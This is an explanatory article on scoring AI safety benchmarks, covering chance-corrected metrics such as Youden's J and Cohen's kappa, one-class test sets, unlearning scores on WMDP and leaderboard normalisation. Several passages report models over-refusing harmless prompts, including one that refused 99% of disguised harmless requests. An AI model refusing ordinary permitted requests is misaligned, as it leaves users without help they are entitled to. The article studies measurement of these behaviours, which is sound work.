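# Chance-corrected and bound-standardised scores for AI safety benchmarks

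## What a raw pass rate measures and how a skewed test set distorts it

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items, usually prompts, that researchers give an AI system to estimate how often it behaves unsafely. Some prompts ask for something dangerous, such as a way to obtain a pathogen. Others only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. A human annotator, or more often a second AI model, marks each response as a pass or a failure, and the main result is the percentage of passes. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) used pass/fail proportions as their main or only metric.

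A raw pass rate depends on both the system's behaviour and the mix of items in the test. If nearly all the items belong to one class, a program that never reads its input can score above 90%. Since the 1880s, statisticians have proposed many corrections for this, all of which start from the same four counts.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose a test holds 100 prompts, 10 of them harmful. A model refuses 8 of the harmful prompts and 9 of the harmless ones.

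| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 (a) | 2 (b) | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 (c) | 81 (d) | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

An item is "flagged" when the scored system marks it as bad, whether a model refuses it, a detector raises an alarm or a judge calls it a violation. The letters stand for shares of all items, so here a = 0.08, b = 0.02, c = 0.09 and d = 0.81. Two numbers determine all the row and column totals, which are called the marginals. The base rate, p = a + b, is the share of items that are truly harmful (0.10), which the designers choose. The flag rate, q = a + c, is the share that the system flags (0.17).

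Accuracy, the raw pass rate on a test with both classes, is a + d, or 89%. The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of harmful items the system flags, a/p = 0.80. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items it flags, c/(1−p) = 0.10. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, a/q = 8/17 ≈ 0.47.

These rates react differently to the mix. If the designers add 900 more harmless prompts and the model refuses a tenth of those too, TPR and FPR stay where they were, because each looks at one class only. Precision drops from 0.47 to 0.07, since 8 correct refusals now sit among 107. Accuracy is a weighted average of the success rates on the two classes:

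accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

The weights are the class shares, so the designers set them, often without meaning to.

Youden's J removes the weights by subtracting FPR from TPR. In the example, J is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. W. J. Youden published it in 1950 as an index for diagnostic tests. Weisstein's *Youden's J Statistic* gives its range as −1 to 1, with 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a test whose true- and false-positive rates are equal. A system that ignores its input flags both classes at the same rate, apart from luck, so its J is about 0. J doesn't show which kind of error a system makes. The textbook chapter *Binary diagnostic tests* compares a test with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 to one with a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.1. Both have a J of 0.6, but a biosecurity team and a biology teacher would probably want different ones.

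### Three systems that ignore their input

The model in the example got 89% of its items right, but a program that refuses nothing would get 90% on the same test. The next table extends the comparison to three programs that ignore the prompt, on test sets with 5%, 50% and 95% harmful items. The random program flags each item on a coin toss, and its figures are averages over many runs.

| Program | TPR | FPR | J | Accuracy, 5% harmful | Accuracy, 50% harmful | Accuracy, 95% harmful |
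|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Flags nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Flags at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A fair coin averages 50% accuracy on any mix, but other random guessers can score much higher on a skewed one. A guesser that flags 5% of items at random on the first set, matching the share of harmful items, would average 90.5% accuracy (0.05² + 0.95²), again with a J of 0. TPR alone can also mislead, since flagging everything gives a perfect TPR on any mix that contains a harmful item.

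### Finley's tornadoes

The best-known real case comes from weather forecasting. In March 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the U.S. Army Signal Corps, began forecasting twice a day whether conditions in each of eighteen districts favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reprints his results for March to May in four blocks. Summed across the blocks, Finley was right in 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts and 2,680 of his 2,703 forecasts of no tornado, which leaves 72 false alarms and 23 missed tornadoes. CAWCR's teaching page, *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, has the same four counts.

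Finley was therefore right in 2,708 of 2,803 forecasts, or 96.6%. Tornadoes struck in only 51 of the 2,803 cases, so a forecaster who always predicted "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

Within weeks, a reader signing only as "G" wrote to *Science* that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%. Beh (2024), who quotes the letter in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that G was the geologist G. K. Gilbert but has found no proof. Gilbert published a fuller reply that September. The philosopher C. S. Peirce followed in November with a short note, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle early in 1885. Between them they proposed most of the scores that forecasters still use.

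| Score | Formula | Finley | Always "no tornado" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley, accuracy | a + d | 0.966 | 0.982 |
| Gilbert, ratio of verification | a / (a + b + c) | 0.228 | 0 |
| Gilbert, ratio of success | (a − pq) / (a + b + c − pq) | 0.216 | 0 |
| Peirce | a/p − c/(1−p) | 0.523 | 0 |
| Doolittle, 1885 | (ad − bc)² / [p(1−p)q(1−q)] | 0.142 | undefined |
| Doolittle, 1888 | 2(ad − bc) / [p(1−q) + q(1−p)] | 0.355 | 0 |

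Gilbert first left out d, the number of easy, correct forecasts of no tornado. He then subtracted the hits that a random forecaster would be expected to get. With 100 warnings and 51 tornadoes in 2,803 cases, that is 100 × 51 / 2,803, or about 1.8 hits, so the subtraction barely changes the result.

Peirce instead imagined a forecaster who puts a fraction i of the questions to an infallible witness and the rest to an ignorant one, who answers "tornado" at a fixed rate j regardless of the facts. The forecaster then correctly predicts a share i + (1−i)j of the real tornadoes and raises false alarms on a share (1−i)j of the quiet days. Subtracting the second share from the first leaves i, which is TPR minus FPR. Beh shows that this is identical to the index Youden published 66 years later. By this reading, Finley forecast as if he knew the answer 52% of the time and predicted a tornado about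 one time in twenty when he didn't. The model in the 100-prompt example behaves as if it recognised 70% of the prompts and refused a third of the rest at random.

Every defined score in the table except accuracy ranks Finley above the constant forecaster, which seems right, since he caught 28 tornadoes and the constant forecaster would have caught none. These scores differ on how good he was, and Peirce's is the highest. CAWCR explains that when the event is rare, the many correct all-clears keep the FPR near zero, so the score approaches the TPR alone. If Finley had raised 144 false alarms instead of 72, his J would have fallen only from 0.52 to 0.50, while his precision would have fallen from 28% to 16%.

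Doolittle's 1885 score squares the association, so a forecaster who is wrong every time earns a perfect 1. His 1888 score is accuracy with chance agreement removed, the formula psychologists later called Cohen's kappa, and he derived it mainly to reject it. He objected that Finley had averaged successes over two different kinds of prediction. Murphy quotes him as writing that removing chance from such an average "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

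### What current safety tests contain

Many safety tests are even more skewed than Finley's data and contain only one class. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard for language models, is a prominent example. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited its June 2026 data, including four datasets made up entirely of prompts that a model ought to refuse. On three of them, the average pass rate across models was between 92% and 94%, so they hardly separate one model from another. The fourth, HarmBench, has 400 prompts and an average pass rate of 67%. On a harmful-only set, the base rate is 1 and the pass rate equals the TPR. The FPR and J are undefined, and a program that refuses everything scores 100%. No later calculation can correct this, because the data contain no harmless items for comparison. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Refusing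 Everything Looks Safe*. One model they tested refused both harmful and harmless requests 99% of the time when they disguised the text.

Benchmarks also differ in whether a higher percentage is better. Do-Not-Answer, an older set of 939 prompts, all harmful, reports the percentage of harmful responses, so a lower score is better. On the Stanford AIMS Lab's *Do-Not-Answer* page, the six models' scores range from 0.3% for Llama-2-7B-chat to 9.1% for ChatGLM2. ChatGLM2 ranks first despite having the worst score, apparently because the site's generic layout ranks higher scores as better.

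Tests of over-refusal contain the other class, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. OR-Bench has some 80,000 of them. The base rate of harmful prompts is 0, the usual percentage is the share refused (the FPR), and a program that answers everything gets a perfect result. *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) adds 200 unsafe contrasts to its 250 safe prompts to catch models that comply with anything. One version of Mistral-7B fully or partly refused only 1.6% of the safe prompts, which would have put it at the top of a harmless-only test, but it also complied with some of the most unsafe requests in the set.

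When a test set contains both safe and unsafe prompts, the overall score depends on how the two error rates are combined. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) pools XSTest into one "wrong rate", which weights the error rate on safe prompts by 250/450 and the error rate on unsafe prompts by 200/450. A model that refuses everything is then wrong 55.6% of the time, and a model that refuses nothing is wrong 44.4% of the time. The second model looks better only because Röttger and colleagues wrote 50 more safe prompts than unsafe ones.

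*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a biosecurity test run on 52 models, is skewed the other way, with 398 prompts that a model should refuse and 144 that it should answer. It wisely reports the two success rates separately. If the prompts were pooled, a program that refuses everything would score 73.4%. GPT-5 mini refused 46.9% of the prompts it should have refused, so its pooled score would be at most 61% even if it answered all 144 of the others correctly.

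The base rate of harmful prompts is harder to determine for *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which has 141 protein-design prompts in 47 matched triples. Each triple keeps the task the same and changes the target from a benign human protein to a borderline pathogen to a dual-use agent or toxin. A separate control set has 15 prompts that a model should refuse. Across 19 models, refusal rates on the 141 prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Whether a high rate is bad depends on whether the 47 dual-use prompts count as harmful. The base rate is one third if they do, but if they are legitimate research, it is 0 and every refusal is a false alarm.

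Detectors are separate classifiers that screen prompts or responses. Their test sets usually contain both classes in whatever proportion the data collection produced. The last three rows below come from *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026).

| Test set | Harmful | Harmless | Accuracy if everything is flagged | Accuracy if nothing is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (in HELM Safety) | 400 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
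| BioTIER | 398 | 144 | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| XSTest | 200 | 250 | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | 46 | 61 | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| BeaverTails | 1,733 | 1,288 | 57.4% | 42.6% |
| Aegis2 Test | 394 | 458 | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| Third detector set | 282 | 1,406 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

The detector study reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, instead of accuracy. A detector that never flags anything gets no credit under F1, but the score still depends on the share of harmful items in the test set. A detector that flags everything would score 0.73 on BeaverTails and 0.29 on the set with 282 harmful items.

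A tester has to measure both error rates rather than rely on a one-class test, because the relation between the two rates seems to vary with the models and the subject. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), the correlation between refusing harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers to toxic ones was −0.03 across 21 open-weight models. One of them, Airavata, did badly at both, refusing 40.7% of the harmless prompts and answering 11.7% of the toxic ones unsafely. On BioTIER, by contrast, the models that refused most reliably also over-refused most.

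### Refusals, alarms and verdicts

Entries in the "flagged" column can come from three sources, which published percentages often combine. A refusal comes from the model itself. An alarm comes from a detector, a separate classifier that may block the exchange before the model answers. A verdict comes from a judge, either a person or a grading model, who labels the finished response for the benchmark.

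Anthropic's documents for its Claude models distinguish over-refusal by the model from false positives by the classifiers. Anthropic defines over-refusal as refusing to respond to benign prompts, and counts as false positives the uses that a classifier "is not intended to block". At the launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said that its safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that some of the requests they catch are harmless. This share is a flag rate, q, from real use. It is compatible with almost any precision because it does not show how many of the flagged sessions were flagged correctly.

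In BioTIER, Marshall and colleagues record a refusal whether the model itself declines or the provider's filter stops the exchange. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the should-refuse prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5% between May and July 2026, while the share of its refusals that came from the provider's interface went from 0% to almost 100%. The 28-point gain could therefore be largely due to a filter, which may not matter much to a user but does matter to anyone who wants to know whether the model learned something.

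The judge needs its own two-by-two table, which compares its verdicts on responses with the truth, usually a careful human label. Those verdicts determine which column each prompt occupies in the model's table, and they depend on the question the judge answers. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), two grading models assess the same responses to harmful prompts. LlamaGuard marks the share with unsafe content, and WildGuard marks the share that are refusals. The two shares need not add up to 100%, because a model can answer a harmful prompt with something innocuous. Al Hasan and Biswas label that outcome "safe compliance" and count it as a success on toxic prompts. BioTIER's graders check only whether the requested substance is present, so an answer wrapped in warnings still counts as a non-refusal.

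The rule for combining judges also affects the pass rate. Stewart and colleagues counted a HarmBench response as a pass only if both of HELM's judges gave it full marks, and a looser rule could only have raised the 67% pass rate. BioTIER's three judges were unanimous on about 96% of the answers they graded, but agreement between judges is a raw percentage too. If most responses fall into one class, judges would agree most of the time even if they usually picked that class without assessing the response carefully.

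## When a correction can change the order of models

Most chance corrections have the same form. They take a raw score s, the level c that a system could reach by chance and the maximum m, and compute

corrected score = (s − c) / (m − c)

The correction rescales scores so that the chance score, c, becomes 0 and the maximum, m, becomes 1. Before calculating anything, a tester can check whether this could change which of two models scores higher. It depends on whether c and m are the same for every model and whether the tester averages results over several tests.

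### One test with one guessing level

If c and m are the same for every model, the correction can't change the models' order. The corrected scores of two models differ by (s₁ − s₂)/(m − c), which has the same sign as s₁ − s₂ because m is larger than c. The correction also divides the sampling error by m − c, so a gap that was too small to trust before the correction is still too small afterwards.

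Multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge work this way. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Researchers use them to test unlearning, altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge, so a lower score is better. Guessing scores 25% on average, so c = 0.25 and m = 1. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4 on average, and solving for k gives the correction. Peirce's half-informed forecaster uses the same idea.

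The next table applies this to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, before and after four unlearning methods. CUT is the method that *The WMDP Benchmark* proposed.

| Model | Biology, raw | Biology, corrected | Cyber, raw | Cyber, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 54.0% | 42.9% | 23.9% |
| with LLMU | 59.5% | 46.0% | 38.2% | 17.6% |
| with SSD | 55.2% | 40.3% | 34.0% | 12.0% |
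| with SCRUB | 45.2% | 26.9% | 38.4% | 17.9% |
| with CUT | 29.3% | 5.7% | 24.9% | −0.1% |

Each corrected column has the same order as the raw column beside it, but the proportional differences between scores change. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), another method reduced Zephyr-7B's score on the cyber questions from 43.1% to 26.5%. That is a 39% drop in the raw score but a 92% drop in the corrected one, from 24.1% to 2.0%. The larger figure is the better estimate of how much knowledge the method removed, provided that a model with no knowledge of the subject would score 25%.

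A correction often wouldn't change the order of models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gave three models the answer options from WMDP's biology questions without the questions, and they still scored between 50% and 55%. The wording of the options apparently gives many answers away. Raising c from 25% to 50% for every model wouldn't change their order, but dropping the guessable questions can. *Deep Ignorance* also trained models on data filtered to remove hazardous biology. On all the questions, the strongly filtered model scored 39.9% and the weakly filtered one 41.2%, but on the questions without shortcuts they scored 34.7% and 33.9%, so the weaker filter looked better. I wouldn't trust either order, since even with all 1,273 biology questions each score has a standard error of more than one percentage point.

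The guessing level can also be too low a floor because some questions are harmless. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that 20 of 128 sampled cyber questions tested knowledge that its human raters did not consider dangerous. The model it used, Gemma 2 9B, scored 58% before unlearning. If unlearning removed only the dangerous knowledge, the model would guess on 108 questions and still get 58% of the other 20 right, for a total of about 30%. The same calculation for Zephyr-7B, which started at 43%, gives 28%. When each model has its own c, the correction can reverse their order. For example, a score of 37% with a floor of 30% corrects to 10%, while 36% with a floor of 28% corrects to 11%.

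### Scores below the guessing level

A score below 25% becomes negative after correction, like the −0.1% in the table. Small shortfalls are usually due to chance. *ICCU* (2026) counts 1,273 biology, 1,987 cyber and 408 chemistry questions in WMDP. In 95% of runs, a model guessing at random would score within 2.4 percentage points of 25% on biology, 1.9 on cyber and 4.2 on chemistry. A model that always picks the same letter can also miss 25%, because its score is the share of questions for which that letter is right.

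A score far below the range that guessing would produce is evidence that the model still has information about the answers. If a model scores 10% on four-option questions, someone who rules out its choice each time and guesses among the other three will average 30%.

Unlearning can plausibly cause this by making the right answer too unlikely. *Compared to What?* (2026) compared models that had unlearned facts about people with a matched model that had never learned them. It measured the log-probability of the correct answer in nats, where each nat lower divides the probability by about 2.7. On Qwen3, the log-probability was 8 nats lower after unlearning with RMU and 23 to 46 nats lower after unlearning with NPO. Part of NPO's effect was general damage, since it also lowered the log-probability of correct answers about people no model had learned about, by 10 to 17 nats. The experiment supports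 this mechanism, but it didn't use WMDP, so it doesn't show that the mechanism explains any particular WMDP score.

Declining to answer has a similar effect on the score. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option to the biology questions, "Sorry, I don't know the answer". The NPO model chose it 94.2% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the original model 12.4%. If "don't know" counts as wrong, the NPO model can score at most about 6%, which is far below the guessing level only because the model rarely picks any other option.

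*EvoMU* (2026) defines forgetting as 1 minus accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, so a model with 10% accuracy scores 0.90 and a model with 25% scores 0.75. But 25% is the accuracy expected from guessing, so the second model looks more like one that never learned the material. Ranking by distance from 25% would reverse the two models, which a linear correction can't do. Some leaderboards set every negative corrected score to 0, which can't reverse two models on one test but can make them tie.

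### Averages over several tests

Correcting for chance can change which of two models has the higher average score, because it stretches scores by different amounts on tests with different guessing levels, such as a four-option test and a two-option test.

| | Four options (c = 25%) | Two options (c = 50%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, raw | 60% | 80% | 70.0% |
| Model Y, raw | 70% | 72% | 71.0% |
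| Model X, corrected | 46.7% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| Model Y, corrected | 60.0% | 44.0% | 52.0% |

Model Y still wins the four-option test and X still wins the two-option test. But the correction divides Y's 10-point lead by 0.75 and X's 8-point lead by 0.5, giving leads of 13.3 and 16 points. In effect, it lowers the four-option test's weight from 50% to 40% and raises the two-option test's from 50% to 60%. X overtakes Y whenever Y's raw lead on the four-option test is between 1 and 1.5 times X's raw lead on the two-option test.

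The corrected order is better if the aim is to average how much each model knows, since a score of 80% on a two-option test suggests that the model knows only 60% of the answers. But the correction also increases noise, and it does so more when there are fewer options. Near the guessing level, a corrected two-option score has about 1.7 times the standard error of a corrected four-option score from the same number of questions.

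Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, made this change in 2024 on its Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six tests of general ability. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* compares the new top ten with the old one, but the company had also replaced the tests, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the correction. The published results list raw and corrected scores side by side, which does isolate it. Yi-1.5-9B-32K has a raw average of 33.1 and Yi-34B-200K has 32.5. After correction they have 19.8 and 20.0, so Yi-34B-200K moves ahead, though a 0.2-point lead is no reason to prefer either model. Its lead on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, grew from 4.8 to 7.1 points, while its 5.1-point deficit on a mathematics test with no answer options stayed the same.

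A correction can change the order of models even on a single test if its subtests have different numbers of options. According to Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*, the reasoning test MuSR has subtests with two, five and three options, and the leaderboard corrects each subtest separately before averaging. Yi-1.5-9B scores higher than Yi-1.5-34B-Chat on MuSR before correction (43.3 to 42.8) but lower after it (12.0 to 13.1).

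Hugging Face's own example of a reversal depends instead on the leaderboard setting a negative corrected score to 0. Model A scores 0 on a test with free-form answers and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40. Their raw averages are 26 and 25. B's corrected score on the two-option test is −20, which the leaderboard changes to 0, so the corrected averages are 2 for A and 5 for B. Without that change, B would average −5 and A would stay ahead. Hugging Face calls 40 an unlucky random score, which is reasonable for a test of 50 questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, it would be more than six standard errors below the score expected from guessing.

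The correction weights a test in proportion to 1/(1 − c), which depends on the number of options and not on how hard the questions are. The mathematics test was one of the two hardest on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, but it got the lowest possible weight because nobody can guess its answers. I therefore think the maintainer Alina Lozovskaia is wrong to say, in InfoQ's *Hugging Face Upgrades Open LLM Leaderboard v2 for Enhanced AI Model Comparison* (2024), that the correction gives more weight to tests where models score close to random.

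A small error in c matters less. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, the leaderboard user ekurtic pointed out that the leaderboard assumed ten options for every MMLU-Pro question, although about 17% have three to nine. The maintainers agreed. The true guessing level must be between 10% and 14%, so correcting c would raise the test's weight from 1.11 to at most 1.16.

It is still unclear whether correcting for guessing makes an average more reliable. Qian, Samuel and colleagues compared it with no rescaling and with two methods based on the spread of the models' scores (*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, 2026). They checked whether scores rose during training, were clearly above chance and ranked 26 small models consistently. No method was best in all four languages, but for accuracy scores, correcting for guessing and leaving scores alone both clearly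 beat the methods based on spread. With those methods, adding a very weak model can also reorder the models already there, because it widens the spread on a test and so lowers that test's weight.

Averaging ranks instead of scores avoids the problem, as *What are the best systems?* (2022) points out, because stretching one test's scores doesn't change how it ranks the models. It also discards the margins between models, so X and Y would tie. A tester could instead choose the weights deliberately. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful prompts that a model doesn't refuse by how common such prompts are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku refused 84.8% of prompts for sexual content and 80.6% of those about violence or extremism, but the sexual prompts were 7.5 times as common in a collection of real chats. By that formula, sexual prompts account for about six times as many unrefused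 requests as those about violence or extremism, although the paper's table shows the two results roughly reversed.

### Corrections that use each model's own flag rate

Cohen's kappa and Loevinger's H can change the order of models within a single test because kappa's chance level and H's maximum depend on each model's flag rate, q. Kappa's chance level is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), the agreement expected from a system that flags items at random at the same rate. When the association is positive, H divides a − pq by its maximum for the given p and q, which is min(p, q) − pq.

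Here are three models on the earlier test of 100 prompts, 10 of them harmful.

| Model refuses | Accuracy | Kappa's chance level | Kappa | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 90.0% | 0 | undefined |
| 2 harmful, 0 harmless | 92% | 88.4% | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 8 harmful, 9 harmless | 89% | 76.4% | 0.53 | 0.76 |

Accuracy ranks the model that refuses 17 prompts last, while kappa ranks it first. Kappa's order seems better here, since this model refuses four times as many harmful prompts as the next-best model. H puts the model that refuses only two prompts first, because both refusals were correct, which is the best possible result for a model that refuses twice. H is therefore a poor guide for a tester worried about the eight harmful prompts that model answered.

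Kappa can change the order of models only on an unbalanced test. If half the items are harmful, its chance level is 50% whatever share of items a model flags, so kappa ranks models exactly as accuracy does. Youden's J can also rank models differently from accuracy on an unbalanced test, but only because it weights the harmful and harmless classes equally.

### Why every correction fails on a one-class test set

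On a test set with only harmful prompts, p = 1 and there are no harmless items, so c = d = 0. Every flagged item is then a harmful one, which means that a = q. Substituting these values gives:

- Kappa: observed agreement is a + d = q, and chance agreement is 1 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = q. Kappa is (q − q)/(1 − q), which is 0 for every model, or 0/0 if the model flags everything.
- Loevinger's H: the numerator is a − pq = q − q = 0, and the denominator is min(1, q) − q = 0. H is 0/0.
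- Standardised lift: the lowest possible overlap is max(0, p + q − 1) = q and the highest is min(p, q) = q. The observed overlap is also q, so the lift is (q − q)/(q − q), or 0/0.

On a set with only harmful prompts, a model that refuses 99% of them and a model that refuses 1% both get a kappa of 0. The refusal rate fixes every cell of the table, so the table can't show whether a model tells harmful prompts from harmless ones. A kappa of 0 here therefore doesn't mean that the model refuses at random. A set with only harmless prompts has the same problem, except that kappa is undefined for a model that refuses nothing.

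The same limit applies to the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts (often disguised) that get a harmful answer. This rate is 1 minus the TPR if every other response counts as a refusal. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time against one model and 10% against another, so the first looks safer. The tester then adds an equal number of harmless prompts. If the first model refuses 60% of them and the second refuses 5%, their kappas are 0.35 and 0.85.

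The harmless prompts need the same disguises as the harmful ones, because undisguised harmless prompts might not have revealed the indiscriminate refusals that Zhang and colleagues found.

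## Subtracting the agreement expected by chance: Cohen's kappa and its alternatives

Jacob Cohen published kappa in 1960 to measure how well two people agree when they sort the same cases into categories. Researchers now also use it to score classifiers, with the true labels in place of one person's answers. Statisticians still disagree about how to define a guess and whether the score should depend on the share of harmful items.

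### From observed agreement to kappa

Observed agreement is the accuracy, a + d, which is 0.89 for the model in the 100-prompt example.

Expected agreement, e, is kappa's chance level. A guesser with the system's own flag rate, q, correctly flags a share pq of all items and correctly passes a share (1 − p)(1 − q), so

e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.10 × 0.17 + 0.90 × 0.83 = 0.764

Shuffling gives the same number. If a tester keeps the true labels in place, puts the system's verdicts in every possible order and averages the agreement, the result is e. Kappa is then

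kappa = (a + d − e) / (1 − e) = 0.126 / 0.236 ≈ 0.53

The denominator is the guesser's expected error rate, so kappa also equals 1 minus the ratio of the model's errors to the guesser's. On 100 prompts, the guesser would average 23.6 errors. The model makes 11, which is 53% fewer.

Warrens (2008), in *On association coefficients for 2X2 tables and properties that do not depend*, derives a second form of kappa from the cells of the table:

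- a − pq = a − (a + b)(a + c) = a(1 − a − b − c) − bc = ad − bc
- d − (1 − p)(1 − q) = d − (c + d)(b + d) = d(1 − b − c − d) − bc = ad − bc
- 1 − e = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), because the four products of the marginals add up to 1

The numerator of kappa is the sum of the first two lines, so

kappa = 2(ad − bc) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

Doolittle derived this score in 1888. Weather forecasters call it the Heidke skill score, after Paul Heidke, who published it in 1926.

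Correcting F1 for chance also gives kappa (Warrens, 2008, *On similarity coefficients for 2x2 tables and correction for chance*). The model's F1 is 0.593 and the guesser's is 0.126, so the corrected score is (0.593 − 0.126)/(1 − 0.126), which is again 0.53. A detector study that reports F1 and a refusal study that reports accuracy would therefore have the same measure after correction.

The correction can be large when most items belong to one class. In *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026) had four language models label comments about vulnerable code, using nine labels that typically don't apply to a given comment. Accuracy was over 75%, but the chance-corrected figure was about half that. They concluded that the models couldn't reliably replace a human annotator.

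### How kappa relates to Youden's J

The four cells can also be written in terms of the two error rates. The harmful row gives a = p × TPR and b = p(1 − TPR), and the harmless row gives c = (1 − p) × FPR and d = (1 − p)(1 − FPR). Multiplying out,

ad − bc = p(1 − p)[TPR(1 − FPR) − FPR(1 − TPR)] = p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR) = p(1 − p)J

and therefore

kappa = J × 2p(1 − p) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

For the model in the example, kappa is 0.70 × 0.18/0.236, or 0.53. The multiplier is 1, and kappa equals J, when half the items are harmful or when the system flags exactly as many items as are harmful (q = p). If harmful items are the minority and J is positive, kappa is below J for a system that flags more items than are harmful and above J for one that flags fewer. The model that refused only two prompts, both harmful, has a J of 0.20 but a kappa of 0.31.

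In the next table, the system's TPR stays at 0.9 and its FPR at 0.1, and only the base rate changes. Phi is the correlation between the verdicts and the true labels.

| Base rate | Accuracy | J | Expected agreement | Kappa | Phi | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 50.0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.80 | 75.6% | 0.59 | 0.62 | 50% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.80 | 88.4% | 0.14 | 0.26 | 8% |

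At a base rate of 1%, 10 of 1,000 prompts are harmful. The system flags 9 of them, misses 1 and wrongly flags 99 harmless prompts, so it makes 100 errors. A guesser that flagged prompts at random at the same rate would make 116 errors on average, so the system makes only 14% fewer.

### A reordering at a 5% base rate

Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts are harmful. The broad detector below has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.08, and the narrow one has a TPR of 0.50 and an FPR of 0.02.

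| System | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Errors | Guesser's errors | Accuracy | Kappa | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 95.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Broad detector | 40 | 76 | 86 | 154 | 91.4% | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Narrow detector | 25 | 19 | 44 | 90 | 95.6% | 0.51 | 0.48 |

The program that flags nothing has higher accuracy than the broad detector but lower kappa. The broad detector catches 40 more harmful prompts but also raises 76 false alarms. Kappa's order is therefore the right one wherever a missed harmful prompt is at least twice as bad as a false alarm, which is true of most safety uses.

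The order of the two detectors is less clear, because kappa ranks the narrow one higher and J ranks the broad one higher. The broad detector catches 15 more harmful prompts but raises 57 more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is more than 3.8 times as bad as a false alarm.

Each score gives misses a certain weight relative to false alarms. Accuracy counts the two errors equally. J counts a miss 19 times as heavily here, because there are 19 harmless prompts for every harmful one. Kappa's weight lies between these and changes with the score. It is close to J's when kappa is near 0 and close to accuracy's when kappa is near 1. At a kappa of 0.5 on this test, one miss lowers the score about 2.6 times as much as one false alarm. Few testers would choose that ratio deliberately, so they should look at the two error rates before using kappa to choose between two working detectors.

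### Four definitions of a guess

Other statisticians kept the form (a + d − e)/(1 − e) but replaced Cohen's e with values based on different assumptions about the guesser.

Scott's pi, from 1955, assumes that both sides guess at the same rate, the average of p and q. Expected agreement is then m² + (1 − m)², where m = (p + q)/2. This makes sense for two interchangeable people who label the same texts, but less sense for a system compared with the truth, because the true share of harmful items doesn't depend on how often the system flags items. Warrens proves that pi is never higher than kappa. The two are equal when p = q.

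The uniform null replaces the guesser with a fair coin, so e is always 0.5 and the score is 2(a + d) − 1. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed this version in 1993 as the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. Despite its name, PABAK only rescales accuracy, so it ranks systems on one test in the same order as accuracy does.

The statistician Kilem Gwet based AC1 on a different assumption, that each rater is certain about some items and flips a fair coin for the rest. When at least one rater flips a coin, the two agree half the time, so chance agreement is half the probability that at least one flips. Nobody can observe that probability, so Gwet approximates it by 4m(1 − m), which is 1 when the raters flag half the items and close to 0 when they flag almost none or almost all. Chance agreement is then 2m(1 − m).

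Here are the four scores on the 100-prompt test, for the model and for two programs that ignore their input.

| Score | Expected agreement for the model | Model | Refuses nothing | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 76.4% | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Scott's pi | 76.6% | 0.53 | −0.05 | −0.82 |
| Uniform null (PABAK) | 50.0% | 0.78 | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 23.4% | 0.86 | 0.89 | −0.78 |

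Only kappa gives 0 to both programs. PABAK and AC1, like accuracy, rank the program that refuses nothing above the model, so they are poor corrections for a skewed safety test.

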